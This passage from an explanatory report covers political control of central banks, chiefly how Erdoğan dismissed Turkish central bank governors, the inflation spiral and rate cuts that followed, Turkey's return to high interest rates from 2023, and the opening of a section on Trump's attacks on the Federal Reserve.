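Markets like Varga's policy, but critics accuse him of ignoring Matolcsy's dealings when Varga was finance minister (Farkas, 2026, *Egyre többen firtatják Varga Mihály személyi felelősségét a Matolcsy-korszakban eltűnt százmilliárdokért*). Varga told parliament in October that his bank had prevented losses of more than 100 billion forints and was clearing up what its former leaders had left behind (Nagy, 2026, *Varga Mihály*).

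Like Orbán in 2010, Magyar has inherited a central bank governor appointed by his opponents. The economist Péter Róna thinks Magyar has left Varga in place to avoid unsettling markets (László, 2026, *Róna Péter tudja, miért tartja posztján Varga Mihályt Magyar Péter*). Removing Varga would be difficult anyway, because the limits on dismissal that the Commission won for Simor in 2012 now protect him until his term ends in 2031. They also protect the two outsiders whom parliament elected by 126 votes to 60 in March 2023, whose terms run until 2029 (Budapest Business Journal, *Lawmakers Pick Central Bank Policymakers*). Unless they resign, Magyar will have to wait for vacancies, as Orbán did.

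## How did Erdoğan take control of Turkey's central bank, and what followed?

Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Turkey's prime minister from 2003 to 2014 and its president since then, dismissed three central bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021. He removed each by a decree published overnight in the official gazette. The next governor cut interest rates while inflation was rising, and annual inflation reached 85.5 per cent in October 2022.

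The bank had been legally independent since 2001, when Turkey reformed it after a financial crisis. Its main goal under the law was stable prices, and its inflation target was 5 per cent. Turkey was not in the EU, so the European Commission could not open a case against it as it had against Hungary.

### Why Erdoğan wanted low rates

In May 2018, five weeks before an election, Erdoğan told Bloomberg that "interest rates are the cause and inflation is the result". He said lower rates would cut costs and so bring prices down. Al-Monitor's *Ankara goes on risky quest to cut interest rates* (2019) also quotes him as saying that the bank was independent but could not use its independence to ignore signals from the president.

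The argument about costs is partly right, since firms pay interest on their loans and may pass it on to customers. But higher rates also reduce spending and make people more willing to hold lira, which makes imports cheaper. Most economists think these effects are much larger, especially in a country that imports most of its energy.

Religion gave the idea a wider audience. Islam forbids usury, and Erdoğan called interest rates the "mother and father of all evil" during the 2018 campaign, according to Business Recorder's *Erdogan calls interest rates 'mother of all evil'; lira slides*. Al-Monitor's *The unorthodox theory behind Erdogan's monetary policy* (2018) reported that investors had for years taken such remarks as talk for pious voters. They stopped thinking so after he repeated his theory to them privately in London. In December 2021, with the lira collapsing, he said that as a Muslim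 he would keep doing what "nas", the religious texts, required.

Erdoğan also made a democratic case for controlling the bank. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish Lira slides after Erdoğan says he wants greater economic control*, he said that the president had to have influence over monetary policy because citizens would blame him for its results. Unlike Nixon, he put his plan to voters. He said before the election that he would use a victory to fight high interest rates, and he won with 52 per cent. But he did not ask parliament to change the bank's goal afterwards, so the law still required the bank to pursue stable prices while he demanded low rates.

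Gürkaynak, Kısacıkoğlu and Lee (2023), in *Exchange rate and inflation under weak monetary policy*, trace the pressure to more ordinary causes. Turkey held elections and referendums so often that the government nearly always wanted fast growth. The government saw high interest rates and high inflation together and concluded that the rates caused the inflation. It had also seen the bank cut rates steeply during the 2008–2009 financial crisis without much inflation, but demand had collapsed then and had since recovered.

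### The neo-Fisherian argument

The best economic case for Erdoğan's claim starts from the Fisher equation, in which the interest rate equals the real interest rate plus expected inflation. Over many years, monetary policy has little effect on the real rate, which depends on how fast the economy grows. So if the real rate is 2 per cent and the policy rate stays at 5 per cent permanently, inflation must eventually settle at 3 per cent. Neo-Fisherian economists, including Martín Uribe and Stephanie Schmitt-Grohé, argue that inflation may even fall immediately after a permanent rate cut, because firms that expect low inflation later raise their prices less now. Cemil Ertem, one of Erdoğan's advisers, wrote in a 2018 newspaper column that this was what the president had meant all along.

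Gürkaynak and colleagues work out what the argument needs by using a simple rule for the policy rate:

$$i = r + \pi^* + \phi(\pi - \pi^*)$$

Here $i$ is the policy rate, $r$ the long-run real rate, $\pi$ actual inflation and $\pi^*$ the inflation target that people believe in. The number $\phi$ measures how strongly the bank reacts when inflation rises above the target.

Suppose $r$ is 2, the target is 5, $\phi$ is 1.5 and inflation is 8 per cent. The rule gives a policy rate of 11.5 per cent. The bank now cuts the rate to 8.5 and promises to keep it low. If people conclude that the bank is aiming for 2 per cent inflation, firms hold back their price rises and inflation falls to 5. With the new target and the same $\phi$, the rule gives 2 + 2 + 1.5 × 3 = 8.5, which is the rate the bank set. Inflation and the policy rate have each fallen by three points, as Erdoğan promised.

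But if people don't believe in the lower target, inflation stays at 8 and they still expect it to return to 5 at best. Only $\phi$ can then change, and it must be 0.5, because 2 + 5 + 0.5 × 3 = 8.5. People conclude that the bank has become soft on inflation. With $\phi$ below 1, real borrowing costs fall as inflation rises, so nothing pulls inflation back, and the fear of higher prices can itself push prices up. The low-inflation outcome still exists in theory, but the economy may never reach it.

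The neo-Fisherian argument therefore works only if people see a rate cut as a sign that the bank is determined to lower inflation. Turks had little reason to see it that way, because their president wanted cheap loans and fast growth and dismissed governors who raised rates.

### The decrees of July 2018

Voters narrowly approved a change from parliamentary to presidential government in a referendum in April 2017. The change took effect on 9 July 2018, when Erdoğan was sworn in for a new term. Parliament had passed a law letting the outgoing cabinet adapt old laws to the new system by decree.

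*Turkey Strips Government of Role in Naming Central Bank Chief* (Ant, 2018) reports that one such decree, published that day, deleted the clause giving the central bank's governor a five-year term and took away the governor's say in choosing deputies. The decree also dropped the requirement that deputies have ten years' experience. A second decree, on 10 July, let the president appoint the governor, the deputies and the members of the Monetary Policy Committee, which sets the policy rate, to four-year terms. Hürriyet Daily News' *President to appoint central bank governor for 4 year period* notes that Erdoğan had just put his son-in-law, Berat Albayrak, in charge of a merged treasury and finance ministry.

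Moving appointments from the cabinet to the president followed from what voters had approved, but removing the governor's protection did not, and the main opposition party, the CHP, challenged it in the Constitutional Court. In a ruling decided in December 2023 and published the following June, the court annulled the president's power to dismiss governors early and gave parliament a year to settle the matter by law, according to Business Recorder. The court reasoned that parliament had authorized the cabinet to adapt laws to the new system, and that many of the decree's provisions went beyond this (Constitutional Court of Turkey's *Press Release concerning the Decision Annulling Certain Provisions of Decree-Law no. 703* (2024)). An Argentine judge had reinstated Redrado within a day, but the Turkish court took more than five years, and by then Erdoğan had used the power repeatedly.

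### Four governors

The table gives the policy rate, the latest official inflation figure and the price of a dollar when each governor arrived and left.

| Governor | In office | Policy rate | Inflation | Lira per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murat Çetinkaya | April 2016 to July 2019 | 7.5% to 24% | 7.5% to 15.7% | 2.8 to 5.6 |
| Murat Uysal | July 2019 to November 2020 | 24% to 10.25% | 15.7% to 11.9% | 5.6 to 8.5 |
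| Naci Ağbal | November 2020 to March 2021 | 10.25% to 19% | 11.9% to 15.6% | 8.5 to 7.2 |
| Şahap Kavcıoğlu | March 2021 to June 2023 | 19% to 8.5% | 15.6% to 39.6% | 7.2 to 23 |

Çetinkaya was slow to raise rates as the lira weakened in 2018. In August a dispute with the United States over Turkey's refusal to release an American pastor turned the lira's decline into a currency crisis. On 13 September his committee raised the policy rate from 17.75 to 24 per cent. Inflation fell from about 25 per cent that autumn to below 16 by the following summer, but the economy went into recession. He kept the rate at 24 per cent, and on 6 July 2019 Erdoğan dismissed him before his term ended in 2020.

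The official reason for dismissing Çetinkaya was that he had missed the bank's targets. Inflation was three times the target, so the dismissal could look like accountability. Hürriyet Daily News' *CHP slams the removal of central bank chief* quotes an opposition politician, Öztrak, asking whether Çetinkaya alone was responsible for inflation. The better objection is that Erdoğan replaced him with someone who did less to fight inflation.

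Uysal, who had been Çetinkaya's deputy, cut the rate by 4.25 points within three weeks and had lowered it to 8.25 per cent by May 2020. The cuts and a surge in lending by state banks helped the economy through the start of the pandemic. They also weakened the lira, and inflation began to rise. Uysal started raising rates again that autumn. Erdoğan dismissed him on 7 November 2020, and Albayrak announced his resignation on Instagram the next day.

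Ağbal was a former finance minister and a long-standing member of Erdoğan's party, so nobody could call him an opponent. He more or less followed textbook advice, raising the rate from 10.25 to 19 per cent in four months, and the lira recovered. The last rise, of two points, came on 18 March 2021, and Erdoğan dismissed him early on 20 March. Reuters, in a history of the four governors carried by Cyprus Mail, reported as a further motive that Ağbal had begun an internal review of the bank's huge dollar sales during Albayrak's time as finance minister. If that is right, the dismissal also protected the president's family, which is hard to defend as democratic direction of the bank.

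Ten days later Erdoğan removed a deputy governor, a namesake of the Murat Çetinkaya he had dismissed in 2019.

Kavcıoğlu, a former member of parliament for Erdoğan's party, had written newspaper columns arguing that high rates cause inflation, but he did not cut them at first. In August 2021, while Erdoğan was publicly calling for lower rates, Kavcıoğlu's committee held the rate at 19 per cent and promised to keep it above inflation. In September he began citing a lower measure of inflation that excludes items such as food and energy, and then cut the rate to 18 per cent although overall inflation was above 19 per cent.

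In early October Reuters reported that Erdoğan was losing confidence in Kavcıoğlu. On 13 October the presidency published a photograph of the two men together, and at midnight Erdoğan removed the deputy governors Semih Tümen and Uğur Namık Küçük and the longest-serving committee member, Abdullah Yavaş. Erdoğan gave no reason. Two people familiar with the bank's discussions told Reuters that Küçük and Yavaş had disagreed with the September rate cut, though Yavaş had missed the meeting. Küçük had also warned that keeping rates too low would mean higher rates later. According to Duvar English's *Erdoğan's central bank overhaul clears way for more rate cuts*, one source said that Kavcıoğlu himself had pushed for the changes.

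Six members of the bank's rate-setting committee took part in the decision to raise the rate to 24 per cent in September 2018 (Central Bank of Turkey's *Press Release on Interest Rates (2018-38)* (2018)). Only one of them, Emrah Şener, was among the six who cut it to 14 per cent in December 2021 (Central Bank of Turkey's *Press Release on Interest Rates (2021-59)* (2021)).

### The spiral

After the October dismissals, the committee cut the rate by two percentage points that month and by one point each in November and December. Meanwhile, official inflation rose from 19.6 per cent in September to 21.3 per cent in November.

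Lira deposits now lost value, so savers bought dollars and gold. A dollar cost less than 9 lira just before the September cut and more than 18 on 20 December. Turkey pays for oil, gas and industrial materials in foreign currency, so the lira's fall made them more expensive, and firms passed the cost on. Some raised prices in advance because they expected the lira to fall again. To protect workers, the government announced a 50 per cent rise in the minimum wage, which economists expected to add between 3.5 and 10 points to inflation. Each rise in expected inflation lowered the policy rate in real terms, which gave savers another reason to sell lira.

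Turkish inflation rose from 36 per cent in December 2021 to 70 per cent the following spring. Officials blamed commodity prices and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, according to Bloomberg's *Turkish Inflation Tops 85% In Likely Peak for This Year* (2022). Both contributed, since Turkey imports a lot of energy and grain, but inflation in Hungary, the highest in the EU, peaked at under 26 per cent. Turkey's central bank resumed cutting interest rates in August 2022, when inflation was near 80 per cent.

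Inflation may have been higher than the official figure. Al-Monitor (2022) reported growing doubts about the statistics office, whose head Erdoğan had replaced in January 2022, weeks after the office published the 36 per cent figure. ENAG, a group of independent Turkish economists, put inflation at 185 per cent in October 2022. Its estimate may be too high, and nobody has shown that officials falsified the index as they did in Argentina.

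That October, official inflation was 85.5 per cent and the policy rate was 10.5 per cent. If prices had kept rising at that pace, the real interest rate would have been about minus 40 per cent. Someone who saved 1,000 lira at the policy rate would have had 1,105 lira a year later, but goods that had cost 1,000 lira would have cost 1,855, so the savings would have bought only about 60 per cent of what they bought before. Subtracting inflation from the policy rate gives minus 75 points, which exaggerates the loss when inflation is this high. Prices actually rose by roughly 61 per cent over the next year, so the saver lost nearly a third of their purchasing power, and anyone who borrowed at that rate gained as much.

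### Substitutes for higher rates

A central bank that won't raise interest rates has to find some other way to stop people from selling its currency and borrowing too much. Turkey tried three, and each turned out to have drawbacks.

In 2019 and 2020 Turkey's state-owned banks sold dollars for lira, which supported the lira's price. The central bank supplied the dollars through swaps, in which two parties exchange currencies and agree to reverse the exchange later. Reuters put the sales at $128 billion. Gürkaynak and colleagues put the loss of reserves at more than $120 billion, and calculate that, excluding dollars borrowed through swaps, the central bank's net reserves were below zero by the end. The lira had fallen anyway, and the central bank no longer had enough dollars to repeat the sales on that scale.

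On 20 December 2021, the day the lira passed 18 to the dollar, Erdoğan's government announced lira deposits protected against a fall in the currency. Savers received the higher of an interest rate close to the policy rate and the percentage rise in the dollar. If a saver deposited 100,000 lira for a year at 14 per cent and the dollar rose by 40 per cent, the commercial bank paid 14,000 lira in interest and the Treasury added 26,000.

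The scheme worked at first. Together with heavy dollar sales and pressure on large depositors, it ended the panic, although at the end of the year a dollar still cost about 60 per cent more than in early September. In effect, the scheme raised interest rates for savers but not for borrowers. Taxpayers and the central bank covered the cost, with the central bank paying for deposits that people had converted from foreign currency. The further the lira fell, the more the state owed. The central bank lost about 818 billion lira in 2023, more than $25 billion, largely because of these deposits. The government had not needed the bank's money when it began pressing for low rates, but those rates created a new burden on public finances.

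**Rationing credit.** Low interest rates increased demand for loans, and firms could borrow lira to buy dollars. In June 2022 the banking regulator stopped new lira loans to firms with large foreign currency holdings. In August the central bank began requiring commercial banks to buy government bonds if they lent at rates far above its own. This forced buying raised bond prices and so lowered yields. The yield on ten-year bonds fell from 23 per cent at the end of 2021 to under 10 per cent a year later, according to FocusEconomics, although inflation was then 64 per cent. Under higher rates, the price of a loan would have determined who borrowed, but now officials' rules largely did.

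### Testing the theory on Turkey

Economists rarely see what happens when a central bank reacts too weakly to inflation for years, because most banks that try it change course. Gürkaynak and colleagues used Turkey as a natural experiment, which required showing that politics rather than the state of the economy had changed the bank's behaviour. Their main evidence is that the government didn't need help with its debts. Public debt fell from about 40 per cent of GDP in 2010 to about 28 per cent in 2017, and investors charged little to insure it against default.

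They then estimated $\phi$, the strength of the bank's reaction to inflation, with monthly data from January 2002 to August 2021, letting it change over time. For the early years they could not reject a value of at least 1, the level needed to keep inflation stable. Around 2010 $\phi$ dropped below 1, and soon after they could not tell it from zero. A second estimate starting in 2011 gave a similar result.

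By this account, the bank lost control about eight years before the 2018 decrees, when no president could dismiss a governor at will. Erdoğan, then prime minister, was complaining in the newspapers about interest rates. To limit the damage, the bank left its announced rate alone and made commercial banks borrow part of their money at higher, less visible rates. So the decrees cannot have caused the original weakness, but they probably made it much worse, because even governors Erdoğan had chosen raised rates when the lira was in trouble, and he could now remove them for it.

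Gürkaynak and colleagues also compared the lira with the currencies of ten emerging economies that had floating exchange rates and inflation targets. From 2003 to September 2021 the price of a dollar rose by about 420 per cent in lira and by about 30 per cent on average in the other currencies, and most of the gap opened after 2011. In a statistical model that separates trends from short-term noise, the trends in Turkish inflation and in the lira's fall moved almost perfectly together. The model also forecast the exchange rate better than the usual benchmark, which predicts no change and which economists have found very hard to beat.

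Gürkaynak and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation between two trends does not establish which causes the other. Turkey also went through a failed coup in 2016, a war across its border in Syria and a decline in the rule of law, any of which could have driven money out. The paper's simulations are also only illustrative, because they use standard textbook values that weren't fitted to Turkey. The autumn of 2021 is better evidence because the rate cuts came on known dates. The lira fell by about 3 per cent on the day of the November decision and 4 per cent on the day of the December one. Over those months, yields on five-year government bonds and interest rates on consumer loans rose while the policy rate fell, the opposite of what Erdoğan wanted. If lenders had believed that lower rates meant lower inflation, they would have accepted lower interest.

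### The government's defence, and who paid

Erdoğan called the policy an "economic independence war" and said it would raise exports, investment, employment and growth. He told critics that he had brought inflation down to about 4 per cent before and would do it again, and that such limited cuts could not have caused the lira's fall, which he blamed on outside attacks (Duvar English's *Turkish lira crashes to new low as Erdoğan demands lower rates*). Inflation did fall to about 4 per cent in 2011, but Gürkaynak and colleagues estimate that the bank had mostly reacted to inflation as textbooks recommend over the preceding decade.

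He had a better case on growth. The economy grew by about 11 per cent in 2021, partly a rebound from the pandemic, and by more than 5 per cent in 2022. Unemployment fell from about 13 per cent in 2020 to just over 10 per cent in 2022. Exports reached a record $254 billion that year. But imports grew faster, and the trade deficit more than doubled to about $110 billion, partly because of energy prices. The cheap lira did not bring the surplus the government had hoped for.

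Many people with jobs, cheap loans or a house did well enough, but wage earners as a group and people with savings in lira lost out. In October 2022 food cost 99 per cent more than a year earlier, transport 117 per cent more and housing 85 per cent more, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Consumer prices increased 3.5 percent in October*. Poorer households spend more of their income on food, so the official average understated the inflation they faced. Employees' share of national income fell from about 30 per cent in 2021 to under 27 per cent in 2022, despite large rises in the minimum wage. Erdoğan conceded that year that his policies had taken a "heavy toll" on the cost of living, BNN Bloomberg reported.

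Erdoğan still won re-election in May 2023, with 52 per cent in a run-off against Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu, whose alliance had promised to restore the bank's independence. Before the vote the government had raised the minimum wage by another 55 per cent and let more than two million people retire early. That looks a lot like the pre-election boom in Nordhaus's theory, but voters had also lived with the policy and heard the alternative before they chose Erdoğan. How freely they chose is open to dispute, since his allies controlled most of the television news, and people who voted for him may have had reasons other than interest rates. Those who did vote for cheap loans soon lost them. On 22 June, less than four weeks after the run-off, a new governor raised the policy rate from 8.5 to 15 per cent (Central Bank of Turkey's *Press Release on Interest Rates (2023-22)* (2023)).

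## Did Turkey's return to orthodox policy in 2023 restore independence?

Turkey's central bank raised its policy rate nine times between June 2023 and March 2024, from 8.5 to 50 per cent. These rises restored orthodox monetary policy, in which a central bank holds interest rates above expected inflation to bring inflation down. It is harder to say whether the rises also restored independence, because Erdoğan chose the people who made them and could still replace those people.

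### Why Erdoğan changed course

In May 2023 Turkey was close to a payments crisis, in which a country runs out of the foreign currency it needs for imports and debts. The central bank had sold large amounts of dollars to keep the lira steady before the election. Its net reserves (its gold and foreign currency minus what it owed in them) had fallen below zero for the first time since 2002. Excluding the dollars it had borrowed through swaps, they were about $60 billion below zero. Turkish borrowers had to repay or renew roughly $200 billion of foreign debt within a year, and the country was importing far more than it exported.

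On 3 June Erdoğan appointed Mehmet Şimşek treasury and finance minister. Investors already knew Şimşek, who had been finance minister and then deputy prime minister in the years before 2018. He said Turkey had no choice but to return to "rational ground". Six days later Hafize Gaye Erkan, a former Goldman Sachs banker who had helped run the American bank First Republic, replaced Kavcıoğlu as governor. Kavcıoğlu became head of the banking regulator.

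In mid-June Erdoğan told reporters that his view of interest rates had not changed, but that he had accepted the steps Şimşek would take with the central bank. He had earlier argued that he should have influence over the bank because voters would blame him for the results. That argument also explains the reversal, because voters would have blamed him for a payments crisis too.

### From 8.5 to 50 per cent

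Erkan started cautiously, first raising the rate to 15 per cent when most economists had expected about 20. The lira fell from about 20 to the dollar at the end of May to 27 in August, and in July the government raised sales and fuel taxes to repair its budget. Prices jumped by more than 9 per cent in each of July and August. At the end of August Erkan raised the rate to 25 per cent, more than the 20 per cent most economists expected. Policy became orthodox in the strict sense only around the end of the year, when the policy rate passed the inflation that market professionals expected over the next twelve months.

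| Month | Policy rate at month's end | Yearly inflation | Monthly inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 15% | 38.2% | 3.9% |
| August 2023 | 25% | 58.9% | 9.1% |
| March 2024 | 50% | 68.5% | 3.2% |
| May 2024 | 50% | 75.5% | 3.4% |
| December 2024 | 47.5% | 44.4% | 1.0% |
| April 2025 | 46% | 37.9% | 3.0% |
| December 2025 | 38% | 30.9% | 0.9% |
| September 2026 | 37% | 29.7% | 1.8% |
| November 2026 | 36% | 30.1% | 1.1% |

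The policy rate of 50 per cent made borrowing expensive, because prices rose by only 38 per cent in the year after the bank reached it. The rate looked too low when yearly inflation was 75 per cent, but that figure included the price jumps of summer 2023, which did not drop out until summer 2024.

Inflation has barely fallen since late 2025. The annual rate was 31.1 per cent in November 2025 and 30.08 per cent in November 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye’s annual inflation at 30.08 percent*. This is partly because the war on Iran that the United States and Israel began in February 2026 raised the price of Turkey's energy imports. The underlying trend looks better. It fell in November even though vegetable prices pushed the annual rate up, according to the central bank's analysis in Anadolu Ajansı's *TCMB, Kasım Ayı Fiyat Gelişmeleri Raporu'nu yayımladı*. The bank's governor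 had put the trend at an annual rate of 23.7 per cent in October, according to Haberler's *TCMB Başkanı Karahan yıllıklandırılmış ana eğilimin yüzde 23,7'ye gerilediğini söyledi* (2026).

### Protected deposits and reserves

Lira deposits that the state had protected against a fall in the currency peaked in August 2023 at about 3.4 trillion lira (around $125 billion), a quarter of all deposits. If savers had all bought dollars at once, the lira would have collapsed. The central bank therefore pushed commercial banks to move customers into ordinary lira deposits, which higher interest rates had made attractive again. It closed the scheme to firms in February 2025 and to almost all other savers that August, when about 440 billion lira remained. The central bank lost about 700 billion lira in 2024, partly on these deposits and partly on the interest it paid to keep lira out of circulation.

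Ordinary lira deposits were about a third of the total in August 2023. The governor told parliament that the lira's share was above 61 per cent by October 2026, according to Yeni Akit's *TCMB Başkanı Karahan* (2026). This is good evidence that people will hold lira at these interest rates, but weaker evidence that they trust the currency, since the bank is paying them well to hold it.

The reserves took longer to recover. Savers bought dollars again before the local elections of March 2024, and net reserves excluding swaps fell to about -$65 billion. Less than a year later they were more than $60 billion. Total reserves rose from under $100 billion in mid-2023 to over $180 billion at the end of 2025, though much of that increase came from the price of gold, which had more than doubled.

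### Erkan's resignation

In January 2024 a Turkish newspaper reported that a central bank employee had accused Erkan's father of interfering in the bank and getting the employee dismissed. Erkan denied it and resigned on 2 February, blaming a campaign against her reputation and saying she wanted to protect her family. Within hours Erdoğan appointed one of her deputies, Fatih Karahan, a former economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and at Amazon.

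Policy carried on as before, and on 21 March 2024 Karahan's committee raised the rate from 45 to 50 per cent, ten days before local elections in which Erdoğan's party finished second in the national vote for the first time. Nordhaus's theory predicts easier money before a vote, so the rate rise is the best evidence that the bank had real room to act. It isn't conclusive, because savers were fleeing the lira that month and a currency crash just before polling day might have cost the government even more votes.

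### İmamoğlu's arrest

On 19 March 2025 police detained Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul and Erdoğan's strongest rival, and a court jailed him four days later on corruption charges. The lira lost more than a tenth of its value within hours of the detention, but recovered most of this the same day because the central bank sold around $12 billion.

The next day the bank raised its overnight lending rate from 44 to 46 per cent and suspended its usual one-week loans to commercial banks at the policy rate of 42.5 per cent. Commercial banks had to borrow overnight instead, so their borrowing costs rose by up to 3.5 points although the policy rate had not changed. On 17 April the committee raised the policy rate itself to 46 per cent. By early May, the bank had sold roughly $50 billion. It did not cut the policy rate again until July.

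The bank responded quickly and with orthodox policy, whereas in autumn 2021 it had cut rates while the lira fell. But an arrest in Turkey caused the shock, and the bank could only respond to its effects. The government said the courts acted on their own, but investors evidently doubted this. Much of the credibility a central bank needs depends on institutions it does not control.

### The war and the targets of 2026

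The bank had cut the policy rate to 37 per cent in January 2026 and left it there at five meetings after the war began. It again made commercial banks borrow overnight, at up to 40 per cent. In August Karahan said the return to one-week loans was normalisation, not a signal, and that he was ready to tighten again if the outlook worsened permanently, according to Haberler's *TCMB Başkanı Karahan* (2026). On 22 October the committee cut the policy rate to 36 per cent and the overnight lending rate to 39 per cent, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye’s Central Bank cuts policy rate by 100bps to 36 percent* (2026).

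Tightening through overnight loans resembles the bank's use of less visible rates under pressure in the early 2010s. Outsiders cannot tell whether the bank is again responding to pressure or has chosen a convenient tool for a shock that officials hope will pass.

The bank has also missed its own goals by more each year.

| End of year | Forecast or target about a year earlier | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
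| 2024 | 36% | 44.4% |
| 2025 | 21% | 30.9% |
| 2026 | 16% | 30.1% in November |

The war explains some of the 2026 miss, but not the first two misses. The government has been just as optimistic. It recently raised its own inflation forecast for the end of 2026 from 16 to 28.4 per cent, according to Xinhua's *Türkiye cuts policy rate by 100 bps in first easing since January* (2026).

In August Karahan forecast inflation of 15 per cent at the end of 2027 and 9 per cent at the end of 2028, on the way to the permanent target of 5 per cent, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Central Bank to release final Inflation report on Nov 12* (2026) reported. On 12 November he raised both the forecasts and the targets for those years to 21 and 13.5 per cent. He said the change "does not carry an easing signal", according to Gulf Times' *Turkish central bank raises inflation forecasts, pledges tight policy* (2026).

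Under the rule that Gürkaynak and colleagues used, a higher inflation target justifies a lower policy rate even if inflation hasn't changed. With a real rate of 2 per cent, inflation of 30 per cent and a reaction strength $\phi$ of 1.5, a target of 15 per cent gives a policy rate of 2 + 15 + 1.5 × 15 = 39.5 per cent. A target of 21 per cent gives 2 + 21 + 1.5 × 9 = 36.5 per cent, which is three points lower. In Karahan's defence, the rule uses the target that people believe in, and few can have believed in 15 per cent. A target the bank might hit is probably more useful than one it will certainly miss, provided it doesn't move again next year.

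### How slowly trust returns

Every month the central bank publishes the inflation that market professionals, firms and households expect over the next twelve months.

| | Expected in August 2024 | Expected in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Market professionals | 29% | 23% |
| Firms | 54% | 36% |
| Households | 73% | 52% |
| *Official inflation over those twelve months* | *33%* | *30%* |

All three groups lowered their expectations, which supports the view that credibility is returning. The professionals were too optimistic both times, and the firms' forecasts were closer in the second year than in the first. Households still expected prices to rise by half after more than two years of high interest rates. In London in November 2026, Karahan conceded that expectations had improved less than he had anticipated at the start of the year, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Central Bank to maintain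 tight policy, Karahan says*. High expectations help keep inflation high, because workers who expect 50 per cent ask for wages to match.

Households overestimate inflation in many countries, so their answers don't prove distrust. But the independent group ENAG put Turkish inflation at 44.57 per cent in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Kasımda yıllık enflasyon* (2026). Households' estimates were about 22 points above the official figure but only about 7 above ENAG's. If ENAG is even partly right, households judged inflation better than the professionals did. If ENAG is wrong, doubts about the statistics office that arose before 2023 are still hurting the government, and a central bank can't remove them by raising rates.

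### The cost of waiting

Turkey has lost less output in bringing inflation down than the recession of 2018 and 2019 might suggest. The economy grew by about 5 per cent in 2023 and between 3 and 4 per cent in each of the next two years, and unemployment fell below 9 per cent. But a broader measure of unemployment, which includes people who want more hours or have stopped looking for work, rose from under a quarter of the labour force to almost 30 per cent, so the official rate understates the harm. Inflation is also still six times the permanent target.

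We can only guess how much harm earlier action would have done, but March 2021 allows a rough comparison. Inflation was 15.6 per cent when Erdoğan dismissed Ağbal that month. If prices had kept rising at that rate, they would have slightly more than doubled by November 2026. By the official index, they were between eight and nine times as high. The pandemic and two wars would have raised Turkish inflation under any governor, and Ağbal's policy would also have led to job losses. But he would have been trying to lower expected inflation from perhaps 15 per cent, while his successors had to start from a far higher rate.

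### Lent or restored?

The case that independence is returning rests on the bank's decisions to raise rates before an election and again after İmamoğlu's arrest, and to pause its cuts for most of 2026. Şimşek has also kept his post throughout. Each year of the current policy makes a return to the old one more damaging for Erdoğan, because savers now hold lira that they could sell.

The opposing case is that nobody has seen the bank refuse Erdoğan, and its independence isn't tested while the two agree. In December 2024, two days after Karahan's first cut, Erdoğan said that rates would definitely come down and that 2025 would be the year for it. They did, but inflation was falling and most economists also wanted cuts.

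Karahan doesn't have much protection either. The Constitutional Court ruled against early dismissals in 2024, but the ruling has not yet helped a governor keep the job, and Erdoğan still replaces the heads of other economic agencies by decree. In October 2026 he formally removed the capital markets regulator's chairman, who had held the post since May and had resigned a day earlier citing his health, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Capital markets chief removed, new finance deputy appointed*. In November Kavcıoğlu resigned from the banking regulator after allegations connected with an investigation into investment funds, according to Euronews' *Kavcıoğlu sonrası atama* (2026). Erdoğan replaced him with Yusuf Kenan Bağır, who had run the central bank's statistics department, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bankacılık Düzenleme ve Denetleme Kurumunun Başkanlığına Yusuf Kenan Bağır atandı*.

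Neither change was about interest rates, and Bağır's background may even reassure investors. The central bank has had turnover too. Bloomberg HT's *Merkez Bankası’nda iki başdanışman görevden ayrıldı* (2026) reported that two senior advisers left in June. Cevdet Akçay, one of three deputies whom Erdoğan appointed in July 2023 to support the new policy, was not among the four who appeared with Karahan in November, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *TCMB Başkan Yardımcıları Özkul, Kara, Karahan ve Akgündüz soruları yanıtladı*. These changes show that Erdoğan could quickly appoint people to carry out a different policy, but not that he wants one.

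Erdoğan would also have an official reason to dismiss Karahan. He dismissed Çetinkaya in 2019 for missing the bank's targets when inflation was three times the permanent goal, and under Karahan it is six times the goal. The second reading therefore seems to describe the bank's legal position better, even if the first turns out to be right about its policy. Karahan's four-year term ends in February 2028, and the next presidential election is due by that May, so a president who wants a boom before the vote will be able to choose a governor shortly beforehand. The bank forecasts that inflation will still be well above 13.5 per cent then.

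## What did Trump's attacks on the Federal Reserve change?

Donald Trump, the US president from 2017 to 2021 and again since January 2025, has attacked the Federal Reserve more openly than any president before him. He has insulted its chairman and tried to dismiss one of its governors, and his Justice Department opened a criminal investigation of the chairman. Yet in September 2026 the Fed, under a new chairman Trump had chosen, raised its policy rate against his wishes. So far the attacks have changed relations between the White House and the Fed much more than interest rates.

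### Breaking the silence, 2018 and 2019

Starting with Bill Clinton in 1993, presidents mostly followed a rule of not commenting on interest rates. Fed officials doubted that the rule would survive Trump. In December 2016, a month before Trump took office, governor Daniel Tarullo told the FOMC that an administration willing to break this precedent could damage the Fed's credibility. *Threats to Central Bank Independence* (Bianchi, Kind and Kung, 2019) quotes his remarks from the transcript.

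Trump attacked the Federal Reserve in public himself, whereas Nixon had left the public attacks on Burns to his aides. Jerome Powell, Trump's choice for chairman, took office in February 2018. Two months later Trump complained on Twitter that Russia and China were devaluing their currencies while the United States "keeps raising interest rates". In July he told CNBC that he was "not thrilled" with the rate increases. By October he was saying that the Fed had gone crazy, and on Christmas Eve he called it the economy's only problem. In August 2019 he asked whether Powell or China's leader, Xi Jinping, was the bigger enemy.

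In December 2018 Bloomberg reported that Trump had discussed firing Powell. The Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, then quoted Trump as saying that he had never suggested firing Powell and did not think he had the right to. The following June, Bloomberg reported that White House lawyers had looked into demoting Powell to an ordinary governor. Powell told Congress in July that he would not leave if Trump tried to fire him. Trump also failed to get three of his choices onto the Board. Stephen Moore and Herman Cain, both supporters of his, withdrew in 2019 after Republican senators objected, and the Senate blocked Judy Shelton in 2020.

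The Fed's decisions do not clearly show whether it resisted Trump or gave in to him. On 18 December 2018 Trump urged it not to make "yet another mistake", and the next day it raised the federal funds rate to between 2.25 and 2.5 per cent, its fourth rise that year. It then stopped raising the rate, and cut it by a quarter of a point in each of July, September and October 2019.

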